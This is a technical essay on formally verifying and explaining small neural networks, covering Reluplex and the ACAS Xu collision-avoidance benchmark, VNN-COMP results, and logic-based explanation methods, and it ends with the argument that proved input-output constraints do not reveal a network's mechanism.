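After about 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input at which the network disagrees with the table it was supposed to replace. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

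In total they checked 171 pairs of a constraint and a network. They proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. One constraint, φ2, accounts for 35 of the refutations. It requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. People later judged these violations acceptable because the networks are biased towards their previous advice, which may have been a turn, so the problem in most of the refuted cases was with the constraint.

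Proofs of this kind took a lot of computing in 2017. Proving φ1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" in the same situations as φ2, took four and a half days and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks. Reluplex ran out of time on some constraints, including φ7, which covers nearly the whole input space of its network.

### What verifiers can do now

Results from the annual contest, VNN-COMP, show the progress since then. Its organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a constraint and a time-out. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

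Seven tools completed the 2025 contest. α,β-CROWN came first, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. *Clip-and-Verify*, a talk by Zhou, Chavez and other members of the α,β-CROWN team, lists it as the winner every year from 2021 to 2025. The tool combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that tools of this type were again the best, so recent progress has come from refining one approach. For example, Davis and colleagues (2026) sped up two existing verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, by having them look ahead before choosing where to split.

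The ACAS Xu networks are now a routine benchmark. The 2025 contest included 186 problems about them, each with a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. Engineers can also buy the tools. MathWorks includes a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, with its MATLAB software.

These benchmarks, all from Kaulen and colleagues' report, show the range of sizes:

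| Benchmark | What the network is for | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 6 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Advice to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 4 |
| Collins RUL | Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 |
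| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

The networks concerned with control are mostly small, with six inputs or fewer, because a few physical quantities describe the situation. That is the setting in which splitting works best and in which people can state a constraint over a wide range of conditions. (LSNC-ReLU and Cersyve include a model of how the machine moves, so they concern the closed loop.)

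The figures for the image networks can overstate progress, because the constraints on them usually cover tiny regions. In a benchmark called MetaRoom, networks with up to 7.4 million parameters must recognise an object while the camera moves, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A problem's inclusion in the contest also doesn't mean that it has been solved. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic method could already verify, to keep it difficult.

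LinearizeNN is particularly close to the idea of describing a network by constraints. Its authors approximated the aircraft's controller by a set of linear formulas, each for one region of the input space. The verifier then has to prove that the controller's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout each region:

Ax + c + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + c + upper margin

If every proof succeeds, the result is a short description of a 203,000-parameter network with a guaranteed limit on the description's error. This is weaker than a complete characterisation, but perhaps more useful, because a person can choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list of constraints. The contest's file format couldn't express the condition, which relates output to input, so the network was rewired to pass its inputs through to its outputs.

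### The worst case and the usual case

Critics can point out that verification is computationally hard. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its input and output. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, lists clauses such as "p or q or not r" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes this clause:

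1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up these results, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal to the number of clauses. The network's inputs can also be fractions, which the construction has to exclude. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this does not exclude them, but the proof is easy to repair by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero for each input x. For x between 0 and 1, that happens only at 0 and 1.

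The usual reply is that the theorem concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, whereas a controller trained on physical data does not encode a logic puzzle. The contest includes some puzzle networks to check the verifiers, because their designer knows the right answers. For other networks, the evidence that verification is feasible comes from trying it, since the theorem does not establish whether any particular controller can feasibly be verified.

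A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one. Reluplex did not have to check them all, because in any moderate box the bounds determine whether most units are on or off, as they did for h1. For all ten constraints, its splits were nested to a depth well below 300.

This advantage shrinks as the box grows, since more units become unstable. Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network gives the same advice everywhere within a distance δ of an input. For one of their five inputs, the proof time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 22 minutes at δ = 0.05 and 4 hours at δ = 0.1. Comparing the outputs for two arbitrary inputs is harder still, because the verifier needs two copies of the network, with twice as many units, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

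The difficulty of proving a constraint also depends on how the network is built, as well as on the function it computes. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2025 contest, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same constraint harder to prove. Engineers can instead train networks to be easier to verify, as in another benchmark whose networks were trained with interval bounds. This may be more practical than waiting for faster verifiers, provided that the network still does its job.

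### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The braking proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the computer in a car rounds every result. Suppose the engineers had required b ≥ 5. The network's output is exactly 5 at one corner of the box, so rounding could produce 4.9999999 there, and the computed output would violate a constraint that the mathematical function satisfies. The actual requirement, b ≥ 4, leaves a margin of 1 m/s², which is far larger than any rounding error in so small a network. Engineers can often handle rounding this way, by proving slightly more than they need.

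Verifiers also make rounding errors, and these are harder to allow for. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

In 2025, the contest's organisers found counterexamples that violated a constraint on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once requiring a clear violation on their own machines and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. These are the numbers of wrong answers, which include counterexamples that a tool claimed to have but did not supply:

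| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox works by sampling, and its author describes its "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound. The other tools are supposed to be sound. Their numbers are higher in the second column because the organisers accepted more counterexamples, each of which contradicts any tool that had reported a proof. Some of those proofs may have been right, since a counterexample within the tolerance may not be a true violation.

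The zeros don't rule out false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark called SoundnessBench to address this problem. Every constraint in it is false, but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof there almost certainly has a bug.

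A more thorough solution is for the verifier to supply a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier. For the braking network, the certificate would list the cases and the arithmetic that rules out each one. In the case where h2 is off, v ≥ 15 and 0.5d ≤ 10 imply v − 0.5d ≥ 5, which contradicts b < 4.

A counterexample can always be checked easily by running the network on it. Certificates for proofs can be very long, since they may have to cover very many cases. Katz and colleagues listed them as future work in 2017. Research on them has grown, but the 2025 and 2026 contest reports still describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. For now, calling a constraint "proved" usually means that a large, complicated program reported a proof, which is good evidence but less certain than the word suggests.

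### Building the constraint into the network

Engineers can avoid the search for a proof by designing the network so that it can't violate the constraint. For the braking rule, they could add a few fixed units after the trained part. These units first compute a minimum braking level:

m = max(0, 4 − max(0, d − 20) − max(0, 15 − v))

For gaps up to 20 m and speeds of at least 15 m/s, both inner terms are zero and m = 4. At larger gaps or lower speeds, m falls gradually to 0. The final output is then

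b′ = b + max(0, m − b)

which is the larger of b and m. So b′ is at least 4 everywhere in the box, whatever the weights of the trained part are. The argument takes two lines and works as well for a hundred million parameters as for ten. The result is still a ReLU network, so engineers can train it with the extra units in place.

The extra units also affect the car outside the box. At a gap of 22 m and a speed of 20 m/s, m is 2, so the car brakes at 2 m/s² or more although the constraint doesn't require it. The output of a ReLU network can't jump, so the minimum braking has to fade out over some distance. An if-statement after the network would avoid this, but then the car could suddenly stop braking as the gap passed 20 m.

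The method can also hide faults. A network that fails to brake at gaps between 11.9 m and 12.1 m would now brake at exactly 4 m/s² there, even if it brakes at 10 m/s² on either side. It satisfies the rule, but the trained part still has the fault. A verifier that checked the trained part alone would have returned a gap in that range as a counterexample, and the engineers could have retrained the network.

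Some constraints are also harder to build in than a minimum. "Braking never decreases as the gap closes" relates the outputs for different inputs, so limiting each output separately can't enforce it. Engineers can guarantee it by restricting the signs of the weights throughout the network, but this also rules out some networks that already satisfy the constraint. The braking network is one example, because h2 on its own reduces braking as the gap closes, even though the network's output never decreases.

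## The case that an explanation should be a proved constraint

Someone must write a constraint down before engineers can prove it or build it into a network. Researchers in formal explainability instead use verifiers to extract constraints from a trained network, without deciding beforehand what it ought to do. They start from one output the network produced, such as braking at 10 m/s², and search for a condition on the input that guarantees that output.

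On this view, an explanation is a logical statement about the network that a program can check. João Marques-Silva, who worked on logic solvers in the 1990s, is one of the view's firmest defenders. He argues in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that explanations without guarantees create distrust when people use them in high-risk settings. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) describe a possible case from medicine in *VERIX*. A dermatologist uses a heuristic method that attributes a diagnosis only to the patient's skin lesions, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses, so the explanation is wrong and hides a bias.

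A small regression tree in Marques-Silva's survey shows how a SHAP score can mislead. The tree has three features and predicts 1/2 for the input he considers. His version of SHAP fixes the features one at a time, in every order, and records how the average prediction changes. With nothing fixed, the average is 13/16. Fixing feature 1 brings it to 1/2, the actual prediction, and fixing other features as well doesn't change it. Yet the averages he lists give feature 1 a score of exactly 0, which is supposed to mean that it contributes nothing. This happens because fixing feature 1 lowers the average in some orders and raises it in others, and the changes cancel. Features 2 and 3 get −1/16 and −1/4.

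### Features that guarantee an output

Let a be the actual input, X the set of possible inputs and S a set of features. S is sufficient for the output f(a) if

for all x in X: if xᵢ = aᵢ for every i in S, then |f(x) − f(a)| ≤ δ

Marques-Silva includes the tolerance δ so that the definition covers numerical outputs. For a classifier, the condition is f(x) = f(a). An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature.

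A contrastive explanation answers the opposite question, which features would have to change for the output to change. It is a minimal set C for which

there is an x in X with xᵢ = aᵢ for every i outside C, and |f(x) − f(a)| > δ

At a gap of 10 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the braking network brakes at 10 m/s². Let X be the engineers' box again, with gaps d from 0 to 20 m and speeds v from 15 to 30 m/s, and let δ be 0. If the speed stays at 20 m/s, then b = 10 for every gap in the box. If the gap stays at 10 m instead, b can be anything from 7.5 to 15, depending on the speed. So the speed alone, {v}, is the only abductive explanation and also the only contrastive one.

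This exposes a familiar fault: at this speed the controller ignores the gap. The SHAP scores for the same input, which gave the gap a quarter of the credit for the braking increase, could easily hide it. The abductive explanation amounts to a constraint that a verifier can prove:

if v = 20 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 20, then b = 10

The answer depends on X. If X included gaps up to 40 m, b would fall from 10 to 0 between 20 m and 40 m, and the explanation would need both features. The answer is less sensitive to δ. Any tolerance below 5 m/s² gives the same result, but at 5 m/s² the empty set is sufficient, because b stays between 5 and 15 throughout the box.

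### Finding one with a verifier

The usual method is a deletion algorithm:

1. Start with S containing every feature.
2. Choose a feature and ask the verifier whether S would still be sufficient without it.
3. If the verifier proves that it would, delete the feature. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep it.
4. Go on until every feature has had one turn.

The algorithm needs only one pass through the features. A feature it had to keep remains necessary later, because deleting other features only gives the output more freedom to change. In the braking example, the verifier proves that the gap can be deleted, then finds a counterexample to deleting the speed, such as d = 10, v = 30, where b = 15.

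If the verifier returns "unknown", the algorithm keeps the feature. The result is still sufficient, but it may contain features that it doesn't need.

Some outputs have several abductive explanations. Suppose the engineer asks why the car braked at 7 m/s² or more, instead of why it braked at exactly 10. A speed of 20 m/s guarantees this for every gap in the box. A gap of 10 m also guarantees it for every speed in the box, since b is then at least 7.5. {v} and {d} are therefore both minimal explanations, and the algorithm returns whichever feature it tried to delete last. The only contrastive explanation is {d, v}, because b drops below 7 only if both features change, for example to a gap of 20 m and a speed of 15 m/s.

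Abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets of features that share a feature with every contrastive explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses this known result to find a minimum explanation, one with the fewest features. A program first collects the contrastive explanations, which are often small and easy to find, and then looks for the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them.

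### VeriX and the taxiing aircraft

VeriX, Wu and colleagues' tool, applies the deletion algorithm to images, with each pixel as a feature. It lets pixels outside the explanation change by at most ε, a fraction of the full brightness range, rather than take any value. It tries to delete the least sensitive pixels first, measuring each pixel's sensitivity by how much the network's confidence changes when that pixel alone changes.

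Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on handwritten digits, with ε at 5%, and on traffic signs, with ε at 0.5%. They compared it with two heuristic methods, LIME and Anchors. These are the average numbers of pixels in an explanation and the average times to find one:

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: time | Signs: pixels | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
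| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

VeriX kept fewer than a quarter of a digit's 784 pixels, including some in the black background. Recognising a 2, for instance, also requires that certain pixels are not white, since otherwise the digit might be a 0 or a 3.

Anchors explanations often failed when they were pasted onto other images from the same collection. After 1,000 such changes, the network's answer had stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations. VeriX's explanations are proved to hold in every case, but only for changes of up to ε, which are far milder than swapping the background. The comparison therefore shows that Anchors is unreliable, but not that VeriX would pass the same test. The small ε also makes VeriX's explanations shorter. For one image of a 0, every pixel was irrelevant at an ε of 1%, so the explanation contained no pixels.

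The aircraft case is closer to control. A camera on the right wing photographs the taxiway, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline from the 27-by-54-pixel picture so that a controller can steer. In one example the true distance was 3.94 m and the network's estimate was 3.91 m. The explanations included the centreline and the more distant edge line, as one would hope, but also a patch of bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, apparently because the network uses the absence of a line there as evidence.

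VeriX doesn't need a formula for which pictures show an aircraft 3.94 m off the centreline, because it checks the network only against the network's own estimate. For the same reason, it can't detect a wrong estimate. Wu and colleagues also suggest that, with ε at 5%, modest changes in brightness would not compromise taxiing. This doesn't follow from the explanations, because a change in the weather alters all the pixels, including those that the proof holds fixed.

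### Decisions over several time steps

A controller makes many decisions in a row, and each affects the next input. Bassan and colleagues extend abductive explanations to such sequences. A k-step explanation is a list of feature sets, one per step, which together guarantee all k of the network's actions. The guarantee covers only sequences allowed by the system's transition relation, which defines the states that can follow each state.

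Suppose the braking controller acts every half second and the vehicle ahead is standing still. From a gap of 10 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the network brakes the car at 10 m/s². Half a second later the car has travelled 8.75 m, so the gap is 1.25 m. Its speed is now 15 m/s, and the network brakes it at 7.5 m/s².

If the engineer explains the second decision by itself, both features are needed, because at 15 m/s the braking falls once the gap exceeds 15 m. Combining the two single-step explanations gives ({v}, {d, v}). But if a car starts at 20 m/s with a gap of at most 20 m, the gap is at most 11.25 m after half a second, and the first speed determines the second. The initial speed therefore accounts for both decisions, so ({v}, ∅) is sufficient.

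A verifier can check a k-step explanation by chaining k copies of the network together, but this makes the proofs much slower. Bassan and colleagues avoid this by starting with every feature of every step fixed, then freeing features in the first step. While all the later states stay fixed, only the first action can change, so one copy of the network is enough. They then move to the second step, and so on. To find minimum explanations, they instead collect contrastive explanations and trace each one back to the earlier steps it depends on.

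They tested these methods on GridWorld, in which a trained agent with eight inputs moves around obstacles on a grid, using 931 sequences of up to 14 steps:

| Method | Average size | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, all steps in one query | 33 | 304 s | 98% |
| Each step separately | 34 | 1 s | 99.9% |
| Minimal, one step after another | 18 | 1 s | 99.7% |
| Minimum, all steps in one query | 14 | 405 s | 29.8% |
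| Minimum, working backwards | 7 | 39 s | 99.7% |

The averages include only the sequences that each method solved, so the fourth row probably reflects easier sequences. In one case, 5 of the 64 inputs over 8 steps guaranteed the agent's whole route. Four of these inputs described part of the agent's location at the start, and the fifth was a sensor reading at the sixth step.

GridWorld is a toy problem, but Bassan and colleagues found similar results for TurtleBot, a real robot platform whose network takes nine inputs, including laser distance readings. They also report that popular heuristic methods were fast but often returned sets of features that did not guarantee the network's actions.

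### From single inputs to regions

An abductive explanation covers very little of the input space. For the braking network, {v} covers only the line v = 20, and a car almost never travels at exactly 20 m/s. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, a survey by Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, compares several remedies. An interval explanation replaces the fixed values with ranges. A space explanation can be any condition on the input that guarantees the output, including one that relates features to each other.

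For the question why b is at least 7, the differences are easy to calculate:

| Kind of explanation | Condition | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | v = 20 | 0% |
| Abductive | d = 10 | 0% |
| Interval, widened from v = 20 | v ≥ 17 | 87% |
| Interval, widened from d = 10 | d ≤ 16 | 80% |
| Space | v − 0.5d ≥ 7 | 99% |

The last condition covers every input in the box at which the network brakes at 7 m/s² or more, and it is not meaningfully longer than the others. Neither interval can match its coverage, because the boundary between braking above and below 7 m/s² is a sloping line.

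Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, find such conditions by Craig interpolation, which extracts them from a proof. The solver first proves that the actual input can't produce a different output. In the braking example, b < 7 is impossible with h2 on, since the speed would have to be under 14 m/s. With h2 off, b < 7 means v − 0.5d < 7, while the actual input has v − 0.5d = 15. Interpolation keeps only what the proof used about the input. A strong interpolant stays close to the input and gives v − 0.5d ≥ 15, which covers 67% of the box. A weak one goes as far as the proof allows and gives v − 0.5d ≥ 7. (A solver may find a different proof, and then it returns a different condition.)

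Labbaf and colleagues tried this on three classifiers. One predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features and has a single layer of 50 hidden units. The second estimates obesity levels from 15 features, and the third recognises digits. On average their tool needed about 0.04 seconds per input for the first, 0.3 seconds for the second and 10 seconds for the third. For the heart network, they compared it with their own versions of the other methods:

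| Method | Features no longer fixed | Inequalities | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8 | 13 | 0.08 s |
| Interval | 79% | 9 | 40 | 0.53 s |
| Space | 100% | 51 | 1 | 0.04 s |

An explanation can free every feature without covering most of the input space. Volumes are hard to calculate in many dimensions, so Labbaf and colleagues checked whether one region contained another. Usually neither the interval region nor the space region contained the other, so the method covers a different region but not always a larger one. Applying interpolation to an interval explanation, however, always produced a strictly larger region.

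They also held all but two features at one patient's values and plotted the resulting condition. One plot connects a high risk of heart attack with greater age and lower blood pressure. Labbaf and colleagues count this among the relations that resemble the real world, but doctors normally worry about high blood pressure. The constraint can still be a correct, proved description of the network. Someone who knows medicine could use it to find a fault in the network, just as {v} reveals one in the braking controller.

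### Describing behaviour beyond one decision

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath et al., 2019) extracts constraints from the on/off states of a network's units, without starting from a particular input. In the braking network, both units are on when d < v. This pattern gives b = 0.5v and covers 96% of the engineers' box.

In a larger network, a pattern that fixes every unit covers only one small region of the input space. Gopinath and colleagues therefore looked for patterns that fix only some units and still guarantee the output, and used a verifier to confirm them. They distinguished properties of the input, which describe a convex region, from properties of a hidden layer, which can cover many separate regions at once. The conditions in a hidden-layer property refer to units inside the network, which have no obvious physical meaning. They applied the method to digit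 recognition and to ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. They measured how general a pattern was by counting the known inputs that fitted it, not the share of the input space it covered.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, combine this idea with interpolation. They fix chosen units in their state at the actual input and add to the explanation the conditions that keep those units in that state. If they fixed both units of the braking network, the explanation for b ≥ 7 would be d < v. The solver would have no cases left to split, and the region would shrink only from 99% to 96% of the box.

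To choose which units to fix, they search for a nearby input that the network classifies differently and leave free any unit that switches between the two inputs. In the braking network, that unit is h2. Fixing h1 excludes no inputs in the box, because h1 is on throughout it. They also ran a small experiment that treats the layers of a network like successive time steps and searches for conditions that relate the units in each layer. Fixing units let them solve some problems that otherwise timed out.

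Temporal logic is well suited to constraints on networks that process sequences. It has operators for "always" and "eventually", so it can express constraints such as "whenever the gap falls below 10 m, the car eventually stops." *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020), by Bishwamittra Ghosh and Daniel Neider, extracts such formulas from recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next. The method proposes a formula, searches for sequences on which the formula and the network give different results, and revises the formula.

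The formulas can be short enough to translate into plain English, and each one describes how the network classifies sequences of any length. But the guarantee is statistical. If a given formula disagrees with the network on more than 1% of all sequences, it has less than a 1% chance of matching the network on every one of 461 random sequences. Such a test could easily miss a rare dangerous sequence.

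In an older approach called rule extraction, researchers approximate a network with readable rules. In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik trained decision trees to imitate networks, running the network to get more examples wherever they needed them. Such a tree covers the whole input space, because every input ends up at some leaf. Its weakness is fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, which researchers usually estimate by sampling. Better fidelity also needs a larger tree. For example, where the network's braking follows b = 0.5v for speeds from 15 to 30 m/s, one linear formula describes it exactly, but a tree that assigns one fixed braking value to each leaf needs at least 8 leaves to stay within 0.5 m/s² of it.

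### Size

The usual complaint about proved explanations is that people can't read them. The digit classifier's space explanations contain 209 inequalities on average, and each inequality can involve many pixels. The weakest form of interpolation, which should cover the largest region of inputs, produced formulas with more than 67,000 inequalities.

Labbaf and colleagues reply that a solver can often discard most of a formula. For a network trained on heart data, removing every inequality the proof didn't need cut one set of explanations from 51 inequalities to about 4 and enlarged the regions they covered. But this removal took 17 seconds instead of 0.04, and it ran out of time on the other two networks. In 2026, Kolárik and colleagues still describe their explanations as large and complex, and rely on separate programs to turn them into pictures within seconds. The pictures are easier to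 understand but usually show only part of what the solver proved.

This objection is weaker for controllers with a few physical inputs. An abductive explanation of an ACAS Xu decision contains at most five features. A space explanation could still be long, because the number of inequalities depends on the network as well as the inputs.

### Running time

The deletion algorithm calls the verifier once per feature, so it needs 784 calls for a 784-pixel image of a digit. Kolárik and colleagues' survey describes a binary search that tests groups of features together and needs on the order of k log m calls, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest explanation. This saves calls when explanations are short, but an explanation of 181 pixels would need roughly 1,700, more than the deletion algorithm.

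Interpolation needs only one call to the solver. In the 2025 experiments, its running time stayed fairly stable as images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, while VeriX slowed steeply. With more hidden layers, however, interpolation slowed more than VeriX. The 2026 method of fixing units addresses this weakness. It can also give the solver hints about which state of each unit to try first, without fixing any units, and Kolárik and colleagues report that these hints made the solver orders of magnitude faster. Their experiments included networks with up to 14 layers, and they claim to explain deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. These networks are small by current standards, and the speed comes partly from proving a claim about a smaller region.

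### Impossible inputs

If the features outside an explanation can take any value, the verifier has to check inputs that could never occur, such as pictures of random noise. The explanation is still true, because a guarantee that holds for all inputs also holds for the realistic ones. But a counterexample that no camera could record may force the algorithm to keep a pixel, which makes the explanation longer than necessary.

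VeriX limits the problem of unrealistic inputs by letting features vary only within ε, so the explanation depends on the choice of ε. The space explanations of 2025 and 2026 restrict each feature to a stated range, but the values in those ranges can still combine into impossible inputs. Fixing units, as in the 2026 method, restricts the explanation to inputs that the network processes similarly, but these can be unrealistic too.

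Physical systems allow a better remedy, because engineers can often write down which combinations are possible. This is why the half-second braking example needed one feature instead of three. However, somebody has to model the physics correctly, and an error could make an explanation too short and therefore false.

### Choosing among explanations

The GridWorld results show how much the choice of explanation can matter. Two methods that both guarantee minimal explanations returned 33 and 18 features on average, while minimum explanations had 7. Trying the least sensitive features first, as VeriX does, helps but does not guarantee a small explanation. On the digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order.

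Interpolation doesn't go through the features in order, but Labbaf and colleagues offer five interpolation algorithms and recommend trying several, since the algorithms' results differ in length and coverage. In 2026 the user can also choose which units to fix. So the newer methods replace the arbitrary choice of feature order with other arbitrary choices, though each result is still proved.

The smallest explanation isn't always the most informative. Fixing either the speed or the gap guarantees braking of at least 7 m/s² (b ≥ 7), so {v} and {d} are both one-feature explanations. An engineer who saw only {v} might conclude that the gap had nothing to do with the decision. The contrastive explanation {d, v} corrects this by showing that the braking would have dropped below 7 m/s² only if the gap and the speed had both been different.

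## The case that input-output constraints do not explain

A verifier can prove that, at 20 m/s, the braking controller's output doesn't change with the gap for any gap up to 20 m, but the proof doesn't explain why. As the gap closes, h1 and h2 inside the network rise by the same amount, and the output is h1 minus h2, so the increases cancel. Critics of the constraint view hold that only an account like this, which names the parts and what they do, explains anything.

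### Describing and explaining

The philosopher Carl Craver calls a model phenomenal if it only describes how something behaves. He considers a model explanatory if it describes the mechanism's parts, what each one does, and how they work together.

Ptolemy's astronomy is a common example of description without explanation. Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre and moved each planet on a small circle whose own centre travelled round a larger one. His model predicted the planets' positions well, including during the weeks when Mars appears to move backwards. But it does not explain the backward motion, which happens because the Earth, on a faster inner orbit, overtakes Mars. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) reports that some linguists similarly complain that language models predict sentences without explaining language.

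The comparison slightly understates the strength of proved constraints, because Ptolemy's predictions were only approximate. Craver's main example is a closer comparison. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately reproduce the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. Craver argues that the equations did not explain the pulse, because Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted the key terms to measured curves without knowing what in the cell membrane let the current through.

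Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply this standard to neural networks. They say that a complete mathematical description of a language model as one enormous function would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They recommend intervening on the network's internal parts because, on their account, X is a direct cause of Y if changing X while holding everything else fixed can change Y.

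Constraints partly meet that definition too. Somebody can change the gap and the speed, and a constraint can specify exactly what happens to the braking as a result. So a constraint can contain causal information about the inputs, but none about the parts.

### Two networks with the same behaviour

The critics' point is easiest to see with a second braking network, which has three hidden units:

k1 = max(0, 0.5v)

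k2 = max(0, 0.5d − 0.5v)

k3 = max(0, 0.5d − v)

b = k1 − k2 + k3

At a gap of 20 m and a speed of 15 m/s, this gives 7.5 − 2.5 + 0 = 5 m/s², the same as the original network. The two agree for every gap and every speed of zero or more because max(0, z) always equals z + max(0, −z). So h1 = v − 0.5d + k3 and h2 = 0.5v − 0.5d + k2, which gives h1 − h2 = 0.5v − k2 + k3.

The original network starts from a demand for braking that rises as the gap closes, and cancels any part of it above half the speed. The three-unit network starts from half the speed and reduces the braking as the gap grows, stopping when the braking reaches zero. Any input-output constraint on this domain is either true of both networks or false of both, so they have the same complete characterisation and abductive explanations.

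*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a network with internal loops and a chain without them. At a chosen delay after each input, both produce every output with exactly the same probability, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

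Training produces such differences without anyone planning them. He and colleagues examined 30 networks trained to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd number of ones, all with 100% accuracy. To find which units represented the answer, they replaced some units' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the output changed to match that input. The smallest group of units that usually changed the output this way had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

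Whether two networks behave alike also depends on what counts as the output. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) discusses two algorithms that small networks learn for adding numbers modulo 59. Both represent a number as a point on a circle. The "clock" algorithm multiplies two points, while the "pizza" algorithm averages them and doubles the resulting angle. Both are meant to give the correct sum, so a constraint on the final answer may not distinguish them. But the network chooses its answer by scoring every candidate, and the pizza scores shrink for some pairs of numbers, so a constraint on the scores could distinguish them.

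### When the difference matters

Suppose engineers want harder braking, 12 m/s² instead of 10, at a gap of 10 m and a speed of 20 m/s. They retrain both networks on this one example by gradient descent, adjusting only the weights in the last line. In the original network, the weight on h1 goes from 1 to 1.12 and the weight on h2 from −1 to −0.96. In the three-unit network, only k1 is on, so only its weight changes, from 1 to 1.2. Both networks now brake at 12 m/s².

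On an open road at 20 m/s, the original network still doesn't brake, but the three-unit network brakes at 2 m/s² however far away the next vehicle is. The networks behaved identically before retraining and were retrained in the same way, so nobody could have predicted from constraints proved beforehand which one would go wrong. Engineers could still catch the fault afterwards by rechecking the old constraints, for example that b = 0 whenever d ≥ 2v.

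The networks also differ outside the domain of the proof. If the car reverses at 2 m/s, so that v = −2, the original network outputs 0 and the three-unit network outputs 1. A verifier would find this difference only if somebody thought to check negative speeds. An engineer who understood what each unit does might notice it without looking for it.

Knowing the mechanism helps most with repair. To make the original network respond to the gap at short range, an engineer can delete h2, which leaves b = max(0, v − 0.5d). Braking then keeps increasing until the gap closes, although at high speeds the network's output would exceed what any car's brakes can deliver. No single deletion repairs the three-unit network. Without k2, for instance, the car would brake harder as the gap grew beyond twice the speed.

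*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the other came from ordinary training. The bred network was far better organised internally. When the researchers varied the weights of such networks, the well-organised ones were much better at changing one feature of a picture while preserving the rest. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that poor internal organisation also harms learning and generalisation in large models.

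Mechanism can matter even inside the verified domain if the hardware is imprecise. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that linear networks with the same input-output behaviour can differ in their sensitivity to noise. The braking networks also differ in this way. Suppose each unit's output can be wrong by 1%. At a gap of 200 m and a speed of 20 m/s, both units of the original network output 0, so the network's output is still 0. The three-unit network computes 10 − 90 + 80 = 0, but its errors could add up to 1.8 m/s².

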